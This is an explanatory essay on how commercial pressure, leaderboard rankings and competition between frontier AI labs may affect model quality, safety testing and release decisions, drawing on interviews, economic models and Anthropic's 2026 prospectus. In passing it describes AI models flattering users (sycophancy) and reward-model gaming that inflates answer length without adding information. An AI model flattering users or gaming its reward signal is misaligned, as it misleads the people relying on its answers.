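# How sales pressure and public leaderboards may shape safety and release decisions at frontier AI labs

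## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They sell these models to businesses and the public. They also compete publicly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that outsiders use to score each new model, and on leaderboards, which rank the models. Critics argue that this competition leads labs to put their effort into scores customers can see, at the expense of accuracy and safety, which are mostly hidden from customers.

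Edwin Chen, who founded and runs Surge AI, has put the argument more plainly than most. His company supplies frontier labs with training data and human evaluations of their models. In a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *The $1B Al company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini on the path*, he said that business buyers look at a model's place on Arena, a public site where visitors vote on AI answers, and ask why they should buy a model that is "only number five". Sales teams have to answer that question, so, he said, the labs have to care about their ranking. He also said that researchers at the labs tell Surge they can only get promoted at the end of the year by climbing the leaderboard, even though they know that doing so will probably make their model worse, and less accurate in particular.

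He said that some labs tune their models for academic benchmarks they don't believe in, because the marketing team must show progress on the same tests that every rival reports. He also worried that labs are starting to optimise for engagement, as social media companies did, and that the easiest way to hook a user is flattery. A model's tendency to flatter or agree with users, even when this is untruthful or against their interest, is usually called sycophancy.

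Chen said that some labs ignore the marketing value of benchmarks and care only about real tasks, and he praised Anthropic as principled. Later that month, on Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), he compared tuning for Arena to optimising for clickbait. He also said that one frontier lab's models had got worse for six to twelve months without anyone knowing, a claim for which he was again the only source.

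### What fifth place on Arena means

Arena was formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking.

A fixed benchmark puts the same questions to every model and usually has a correct answer for each. On Arena, the questions change with every visitor, and the result depends on the visitor's preference rather than an answer key. This makes the questions hard to memorise in advance and lets Arena measure qualities such as tone, for which no answer key could exist. It also means that a false answer can win if the voter doesn't check it. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), an Iranian news agency's account of the rankings, describes how Arena tried to address this in 2026 by adding a factuality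 measure that extracts the checkable claims from answers and verifies them. According to the same account, by August 2026 Arena's main text table was based on more than 7.9 million votes and covered 394 models.

Each model's Arena score comes from its wins and losses, through a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is

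P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

The gap between first place and fifth can be small. In the table for 23–29 November 2026, published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1507. For a 20-point gap, the formula predicts that the leader will win about 53 of every 100 votes between the two, excluding ties. Tenth place was only six points below fifth, within the margins of error. On Arena's separate table for front-end web development, Claude Opus 5.5, at a different setting, came second.

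So a buyer who rejected the fifth-ranked model on the main leaderboard would be acting on a slight difference in strangers' preferences, and perhaps using the wrong leaderboard for the intended task. This doesn't refute Chen, because buyers may well treat rank as a mark of quality without asking how large the gap is, and a sales team would still have to deal with that.

### How much weight Chen's account can bear

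Chen's account is second-hand. When he told the story about rank and promotion, he named no lab, researcher, customer or lost sale, and he did not say how many researchers had told him the same thing. "The only way I'm going to get promoted" could be a view held across a department or one person's complaint after a bad review. Even an accurate report of the remark would show only what the researcher believed about promotion and expected to happen to the model, not that the model got worse.

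He also has a commercial interest. Surge recruits specialists who read answers slowly and check them, which makes it a direct rival to crowd voting. Surge AI's *Frontier Data for Enterprise* offers the company's services to businesses "choosing between models with no benchmark you trust". Days before the podcast, Surge AI published a furious attack on Arena, reporting that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it had reviewed. It then released its own rankings. Professional writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons for its writing leaderboard, Hemingway-bench. Surge AI also lists Antidote, which it advertises as a corrective to Arena's quick votes, and an index of office work, both from 2026.

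Surge AI celebrated when Anthropic cited two Surge benchmarks in the system card for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it invited other labs to get in touch. A system card is the document in which a lab reports the safety tests of a model it releases. Surge therefore doesn't object to labs showing off scores as such. It gains whenever a lab or a buyer loses faith in Arena and looks for a replacement.

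However, Chen is well placed to know. He worked as a research scientist at Google, Facebook and Twitter before he founded Surge, according to Lenny's Podcast's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*. Unsupervised Learning lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among Surge's customers, and Vinn and Hu (2025), in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, reported for Reuters that Surge had taken in over $1 billion in a year. People at the labs do talk to him, and a supplier has some reason not to insult its clients. Yet in the Lenny's Podcast interview he criticised OpenAI, bringing up ChatGPT's sycophancy and asking whether products like Sora, its video generator, help or hurt humanity. The story about rank and promotion was safer to tell, since he didn't attribute it to a particular lab.

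LMArena agrees with part of what Chen says. It has told its voters that their preferences have already changed how labs train models and "which ones get released". Although this comes from the opposing camp, it is weak confirmation, because both sides have a motive to overstate Arena's influence. Arena benefits if people think it steers the industry, while Surge does if people think Arena steers it badly. Chen's account is a good reason to look for better evidence, but it can't replace that evidence.

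### Five links in the argument

The claim is really several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

1. Buyers reward rank. Customers choose a model, or pay more for it, because it stands higher on a public table.
2. Labs reward staff for rank. Promotion, pay or prestige inside a lab depends on visible scores.
3. Rank can rise without a better model. A lab can gain places through style, selection or special preparation while the model it sells stays as it was.
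4. Training for rank or approval does harm. The changes that win votes or please users make the model less accurate or less safe.
5. Commercial pressure changes testing and release. Labs shorten safety tests, lower their standards or launch early in order to keep up.

Chen's story depends on all of the first four. If buyers ignore Arena and run trials on their own work, the sales team has nothing to pass on, although researchers might still chase rank for prestige. If a model can rise in the rankings only by getting better, a lab that promotes people for raising its models' rank is doing what its customers would want.

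The harm can also arise without a leaderboard. A lab that trains on its own users' approval to keep them subscribed could end up with a flattering model. The last link also goes beyond Chen's remark about sales and promotion, which was about how labs train models, not how long they test them. A lab might rush a launch because a competitor has just announced one, without caring where either model ranks.

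### From training to release

Following a model from training to launch helps show where a sales or ranking concern could enter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process in some detail. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users. It covers one lab in the spring of 2025, and other labs' processes may differ.

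Post-training starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large collection of it, and shapes how the model answers, refuses and behaves. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. A reward signal is the number that this process pushes the model to increase. OpenAI combines several, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights matter a great deal because, when the truthful answer is not the most pleasing one, a heavier weight on pleasing users makes the model's answers more popular but less truthful.

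The people who run post-training choose the data and the signals. On Lenny's Podcast, Chen called this work partly an art, in which the team's taste matters. Concern about rankings can affect these choices without anyone deciding to neglect safety. A team that wants a higher Arena score can add examples in the style that voters prefer, or give more weight to user signals such as thumbs up, thumbs down and choices between two answers.

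Post-training usually produces several candidate versions of a model, and the lab has to choose one. OpenAI runs what it calls offline evaluations, which test a candidate on mathematics, coding, chat and personality before any user has access to it. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length and report how it feels to use. Labs can use Arena at this stage too, because LMArena's leaderboard policy lets them enter several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a lab chooses a version based on those results, leaderboard rank influences the release decision before the public has heard of the model.

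Safety tests come next. In 2025, the OpenAI tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested how models answered questions about suicide and health, and checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Red teams inside and outside the company attacked those advanced models to find weaknesses. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods confidently), but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. In May 2025, it promised to treat both as grounds for blocking a launch. Commercial pressure at this stage would mean less time for testers, a lower standard for passing, or managers approving a launch despite a bad result.

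A candidate that passes goes into an A/B test, in which the lab gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of the others. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. These measures nearly coincide with the lab's commercial interest, because a version that people like and use more will, other things equal, also sell better.

Someone then decides to launch the model, and for a big launch OpenAI publishes a system card. It is unclear who makes that decision. OpenAI's account of its 2025 decision uses "we" throughout and names no executive or committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the people responsible for sales or growth had a say, or whether the safety staff could have stopped them. Labs also have safety frameworks, which are written policies on the tests and safeguards a model needs before release or further training.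 A framework can limit decision-makers if they follow it and don't rewrite it when it becomes expensive to follow.

### Three kinds of harm

"Worse" and "less safe" cover very different failures. Model quality means accuracy and following instructions. A low-quality model gets a contract clause wrong, or writes two pages when the user asked for two lines. Everyday safety concerns ordinary users who mean no harm, and failures include sycophancy and bad advice to someone who is ill or in distress. Severe-risk safety concerns rare, large-scale events, such as a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or a model acting outside the limits its operators set, which is called loss of control.

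Researchers can measure quality directly by having experts check answers. Everyday safety is harder to measure because many problems appear only over long conversations and the labs hold most of the records. For severe risks, there may be no disasters to count, so an investigator has to examine the lab's conduct instead: how long testers had, what safeguards the lab required, and whether it ever held back a model to its own disadvantage.

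OpenAI also treated the three differently in 2025. It checked for dangerous cyber and biological abilities before launching its most advanced models, but it had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy. Problems caused by pressure to please could therefore get through the checks on everyday behaviour much more easily than through the checks on weapons. Chen's complaint is about hallucination and flattery. Even if he is right about both, that would not show whether the same labs would release a model they knew to be dangerous in order to win a sale.

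## Why would a visible score crowd out accuracy and safety?

Chen described researchers who chase a ranking while believing it makes their model worse. Economists have a standard explanation for such behaviour that doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

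On this theory, opponents of test-based bonuses for teachers have a point. A bonus makes teachers work harder at the tested skills, but their attention is limited, and every hour they spend on anything else costs them part of the bonus. A larger bonus therefore draws more attention away from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that employers should reward a measurable task less when competing tasks are hard to measure, and sometimes not at all.

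### A team with ten weeks

In this invented example, a post-training team has 10 weeks to divide between raising its leaderboard score and making its model more reliable. Each kind of work yields the square root of the weeks spent on it, so each extra week adds less than the one before. If the team's reviewers count both equally, the best split is 5 weeks on each, for a total value of 4.47.

Now suppose the reviewers give three times as much credit for the score. The team will choose the number of weeks x that maximises

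3√x + √(10 − x),

which is 9 weeks on the score and 1 on reliability. The score part rises from 2.24 to 3, while reliability falls from 2.24 to 1. The lab still needs both equally, so the total value to it falls to 4. Everyone has worked the full ten weeks, and the number that the reviewers watch has gone up by a third.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a starker result, that even a small bonus can be worse than a fixed fee. Their example is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If an hour of either kind of work takes the same effort, any bonus for speed moves all of the builder's effort to speed. The result assumes that people do some work without a bonus and divide their time as the owner asks when they gain nothing by doing otherwise. Both assumptions seem reasonable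 for researchers who care about what they build.

The effect depends largely on whether the measured and unmeasured work compete. If effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the same theory implies that an employer should reward the measured task more. Training that improves a model's reasoning may well both raise its rank and reduce its errors, so a lab that promotes people for rank would also gain some accuracy. Work on tone and formatting probably doesn't improve accuracy.

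A lab can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers do best to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the remaining tasks to another. For a lab, this could mean having safety testers whose promotion doesn't depend on the launch. Rules can partly replace rewards, since a team gains nothing by neglecting tests if the lab won't launch without them.

### Goodhart's law

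Even a score that accurately measures one part of the job can stop doing so when people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it a year later. Most people now know it as the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

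In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished several mechanisms behind the saying, including selection on a noisy measure. Suppose a lab scores many versions of a model, perhaps in private, and picks the highest. Each score depends partly on quality and partly on luck, such as which questions came up and who happened to vote. The winner is probably both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its quality. If quality and luck vary equally across the versions and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, only 10 points above the mean in quality.

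This makes the published number misleading, but the lab still gets a better version than it would by picking at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it. The danger is greater when the measure is sometimes badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the result depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the true goal. If these gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and pushing the score up further can be useless or harmful.

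The other mechanism involves features that accompany quality but don't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to predict how much people will like an answer, may then learn to score answers higher for length itself. If a lab trains its AI to score well on that reward model, the answers get longer but no more informative.

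More votes would reduce the role of luck but wouldn't fix the padding. With millions of votes, Arena can measure quite precisely how much visitors like a style of answer, but a buyer could still learn very little from this about whether the answers are true. The padding also wastes readers' time.

### Racing against rivals

The problems described so far could affect even a lab with no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what competition adds, using a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its result is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest result wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster.

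A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions when μ is low.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is short if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that n teams all choose safety s, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at

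s = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. So safety falls as the number of rivals or the enmity between them rises.

The teams' knowledge of each other matters too. Putting e = 1 and μ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
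| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader skimps when the second team is close behind. Ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

More rivals can sometimes reduce the risk. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. With μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

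A public leaderboard gives every lab a regular estimate of how close its rivals are. By this reasoning, it could increase the danger even if no customer looked at it. But the percentages themselves deserve little weight.

The race model has a single finish line and a single prize, while labs release new AI models every few months and several labs sell them at the same time. The race model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. It is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that each team counts a disaster as a total loss to itself. A lab that expected other people to bear most of the harm would have less reason to be careful.

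The race model also differs from the teacher's case in that its teams know exactly how safe they are and skimp on safety anyway, so better safety measurements wouldn't be enough to stop them.

### Evidence from protein research

Good evidence on racing comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from a public database that records how well each structure fits the experimental data. This let them measure the quality of the work separately from the protein's importance. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting citations from facts scientists knew before starting work on it, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it.

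They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be part of a race. Scientists finished them about two and a half months faster, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The same researchers did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their others, so careless researchers choosing famous proteins can't fully explain the gap in quality.

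Controlling for size and complexity, since important proteins might be harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also used a comparison group, the structural-genomics consortia, whose mission was to map many proteins and share the results. The consortia published only about a fifth of their structures in journals and had less reason to race. Quality also fell as potential rose in the consortia, but much less steeply. The difference between the two groups suggests that competition lowered the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein consider a conservative estimate.

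They also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Those told they very likely had a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned less quality checking, but only 3.4% less on the study's index. A larger survey found similar effects in most of the other sciences it covered, though fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted completed it.

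People can rush even when losing a race wouldn't ruin them. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that winners got more attention, but not all of it, and that scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. The protein database's quality measures were also objective and public, so experts could see poor work. Scientists still rushed because being first brought rewards that careful work didn't.

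Hill and Stein list three conditions another field would need to meet to show the same pattern: people must agree on which projects are valuable, losing must carry a real penalty, and less time must mean lower quality. Frontier labs plausibly meet the first two. The third probably holds for safety testing, because testers find more problems with more time. It holds less clearly for training, where a new idea can improve a model quickly.

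Protein structures and AI models also differ in how easily they can be repaired. Later work closed about 75% of the quality gap in protein structures, but it usually required a new experiment, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. A lab can often update a model on its own servers within days, so rushing may do less harm when the fault is easy to find and fix, though an update can't undo harm that has already happened. The protein study therefore supports the claim that racing can reduce care, but it can't show how much testing AI labs cut, or whether they cut the tests that matter most.

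### When competition should improve safety

Competition also gives companies reasons to be careful. A business that runs a model on its own documents can count the errors and switch to a rival. Subscribers can cancel any month, and a lab that releases a bad model also risks lawsuits. Where buyers can judge quality, a lab that neglects it should lose business to more careful rivals.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's work supports part of this argument. They noted that contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, while contracts for home remodelling rarely do. They argued that this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so they can reward speed without getting shoddy work. Similarly, a bank with its own testing team can specify and check the quality of an AI model it buys, but a person using a chatbot at home usually can't.

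Customer complaints could undo most of the loss even if buyers don't notice every failure. In the ten-week example, if complaints led the reviewers to give reliability two-thirds as much credit as the score, the team would spend about 7 weeks on the score and 3 on reliability. Total value would recover to 4.39, close to the original 4.47.

A simple calculation shows when this correction should work. Suppose a lab gains G by launching early with a fault. With probability p, people discover the fault and trace it to the lab, which then loses future business worth V and pays damages L. Launching early pays only if

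G > p × (V + L).

Suppose G is 10 and the lab would lose 50 if discovered. If the chance of discovery is one half, the expected loss is 25 and the lab should wait. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 5 and the lab gains by launching. Delayed discovery has a similar effect. If the lab discounts future losses by 20% a year, an expected loss of 25 in five years' time counts as only about 8 today, so the lab again gains by launching.

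Competition changes both sides of this comparison. A rival's approaching launch raises G because the lab could lose sales by waiting. Easy switching raises V because unhappy customers can leave more readily. But if price competition leaves little profit on each customer, V falls because the lab loses less when one leaves.

The effect should therefore vary with the kind of harm. A programmer notices within hours when a model writes broken code, and can cancel their subscription. A mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until a dispute years later. A user who is flattered may never see a fault, and may even give the answer a thumbs up. The victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to plan may not be customers, so the lab may lose little business over it unless courts or regulators penalize the lab or the public reacts angrily.

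The prospect of a disaster large enough to destroy the company could still make a lab cautious. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and the harm to outsiders could be far greater. One lab's disaster could also bring regulation or public hostility to all labs, so each lab gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This gives labs a reason to prefer slowing down together to slowing down alone.

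People at a lab may also differ in how much reason they have to be careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that people take better care of assets they own, and customer goodwill was one of the assets they discussed. A lab's shareholders own its reputation. A researcher hoping for promotion has a much smaller stake in it, unless a large part of their pay is in shares. So a lab could have strong commercial reasons to protect its reputation and still promote people for work that puts that reputation at risk.

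## Do customers, investors and employers reward a high rank?

The business buyers in Chen's story balked at a model in fifth place, but many developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 even though it ranked 20th on Arena. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that it was the model he used every day. He had grown suspicious of Arena because Claude so rarely reached its top ten.

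He also published a usage table from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send work to many labs' models and switch quickly between them. The table ranked models by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) they had processed that month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 1.21 trillion. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had 1.04 trillion and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had 503 billion.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought such a table might one day rival Arena. In a post that Willison quoted, he argued that OpenRouter's customers have real work to do, run their own private tests and have good reason to choose well, so their choices reflect a model's ability and cost combined. If he is right, some of the buyers best placed to judge quality weren't following Arena's rankings.

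OpenRouter's table has weaknesses too. Willison pointed out that one large customer could change the order by switching models. Counting tokens also favours cheap models that developers use for bulk work. For example, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, another developer platform, in August 2026, but nearly two-thirds of the spending went to Anthropic. If both figures cover the same traffic, customers paid Anthropic at least about twice as much per token for its models as they paid for open ones. Price matters to these buyers, but many will pay extra for a model they think is better.

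### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, as Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. According to press accounts, it also overtook OpenAI in revenue and among corporate customers. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page written for investors, puts Claude's share of companies' AI coding work at between 42% and 54%, and OpenAI's at about 21%. Inter Capital attributes these numbers only to "independent enterprise survey data" and doesn't say who was surveyed or who paid for the survey.

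These sales show that a low rank on the main leaderboard doesn't have to ruin a lab. A high rank may still help, since Anthropic might have sold more from first place. In addition, most of the revenue came from later models, some of which may have ranked much higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Buyers may also have looked at a different leaderboard. In mid-2025 xAI was trying to overtake Claude on Arena's web development leaderboard, so Claude must have been doing well there. A company that wanted help with programming could have bought from Anthropic because of that ranking.

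A ranking could also matter only early in a purchase. Arena's main table lists hundreds of models, more than a company can test, so a buyer might shortlist a few well-known or highly ranked ones, try them on its own work, and then choose based on accuracy, price and security. In that case, Chen's salesperson would face the awkward question at the first meeting, but rank wouldn't decide the contract. Still, a buyer who tested only Arena's top ten in April 2025 would have missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that model's customers must have found it some other way.

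Businesses probably came to AI products partly through their own employees. When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, it told investors that people who try Claude themselves "become advocates within their organizations". The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company calling these individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that they bring in potential business customers. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom had described their free versions in much the same way.

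Popular taste can therefore affect corporate sales indirectly. Someone might try a model because it tops a public leaderboard, like its style, and then ask their employer to pay for it. But by the time they recommend it at work, they have usually used it for longer than an Arena visitor spends comparing two answers. They may have noticed mistakes that a visitor voting quickly would miss, although they may also have come to like the model because it flatters them.

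The largest contracts probably depend less on public leaderboards, because customers that big can afford to run thorough tests of their own. According to The New Republic, two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's first-half revenue was about $16.3 billion, so together the two would have spent more than $3 billion in six months.

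Asking buyers for their reasons would be better than inferring them from sales. A useful survey would separate what buyers consulted when drawing up a shortlist from what decided the purchase. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* offers only an opinion, that Anthropic must deliver results at scale, "not just technical benchmarks", because buyers want more than hype. As an analyst firm, Futurum has little to gain from telling companies that a free public leaderboard is enough. The share of buyers who consult rankings, and the share who let rankings decide, are still unknown.

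### Do business buyers reward safety?

A business that wants a reliable model isn't necessarily asking for a safe one, since a dangerous model may harm people who aren't its customers. Inter Capital names reliability for regulated industries as one of Claude's main selling points, along with coding. It attributes the reputation for reliability to Anthropic's legal structure and regular publication of safety research. If this is right, safety research can bring in sales even from customers who never read it, because they take it as a sign of a careful supplier. But Inter Capital is explaining to investors why the company is attractive, and the effect of this reputation on sales is hard to separate from the effect of the quality of Claude's code.

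Customers seem to notice when quality slips. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but only about 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributed the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. He wrote that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentioned data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model and a possible seasonal dip in use. This is one observer's explanation for one quarter, but it fits the idea that business buyers are fairly quick to spend less on a disappointing model.

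The same buyers may resist safeguards that interrupt their work. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse. Anthropic, which was about to publish the documents for its share sale, announced that its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described Anthropic's tone as "commercially friendly".

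A filter can intervene less often without protecting less. Suppose a filter stops 100 biology questions, of which 5 are dangerous. Cutting the interventions by 85% leaves 15. If the lab does this with a more accurate filter that still stops all 5 dangerous questions, customers benefit without any loss of safety. But some dangerous questions could get through if the lab only makes the filter less sensitive. Customers would notice fewer interventions in both cases, but they couldn't see how many dangerous questions the filter still stops.

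The US government, a very large customer, has penalized Anthropic for restricting how its models can be used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to allow the government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

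Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or decide not to buy. The dispute was as much about politics and military policy as about safety, but it shows that a lab can lose business by refusing to do what a customer wants, even when its model works well.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

A US company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), Anthropic said that it is a public benefit corporation. The law requires such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

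Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to business risks. SpaceX's comparable list took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic acknowledged that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". The race model of Armstrong and colleagues includes a similar trade-off, in which each precaution slows a team down.

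Anthropic also warned that failing to manage AI safety could hurt its brand and financial results, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. The company said it might discover a model's dangerous ability only after launch and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at considerable expense. Nolan quotes its warning that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic added that a serious accident at any frontier lab could damage the AI industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

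This account of the incentives is sensible, but a list of risk factors is weak evidence of how managers behave. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders may sue if they later find that managers hid one. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, said in the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Its warnings don't show how much revenue it would give up when such a call is difficult.

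thezvi argued that the prospectus was disappointing because Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it would look more like a normal company. As he read it, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

When trading in Anthropic's shares began, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace both training and deployment, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise goes further than the prospectus as thezvi reads it, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. It will mean more if Anthropic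 keeps it when a delay costs a lot of money.

Delaying a release could be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. This figure probably overstates the cost of waiting, because many customers routinely switch to each new version and would otherwise have kept using the old one. But a lab that launched nothing for six months while its rivals kept releasing models could lose a lot of sales.

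Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. Four quarters at its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could still pay after a poor quarter. Over several years, though, it can meet these commitments only by selling much more or raising more money.

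### What investors paid for

Willison wrote in 2025 that billions of dollars of investment depended on Arena scores. This is plausible, since a young lab with few sales has little else to show investors, but he offered no measurement.

Economists could measure the effect with an event study, which compares what a share did on a given day with what it would normally have done. They calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

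where α is the share's usual return when the market is flat and β is how strongly it tends to move with the market. If α is zero and β is 1.5, a 2% fall in the market predicts a 3% fall in the share. A fall of only 1% would then be an abnormal return of 2 percentage points.

A model usually enters the rankings around the time of its launch, so a change in share price may reflect the model's abilities, its price or the publicity rather than its rank. A better test would be to examine share prices on a day when Arena changed its scoring method and reordered existing models, with no launch at the same time.

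Researchers have also had few suitable shares to study. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX sells rocket launches as well as AI. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, which is too recent to estimate how their price normally moves.

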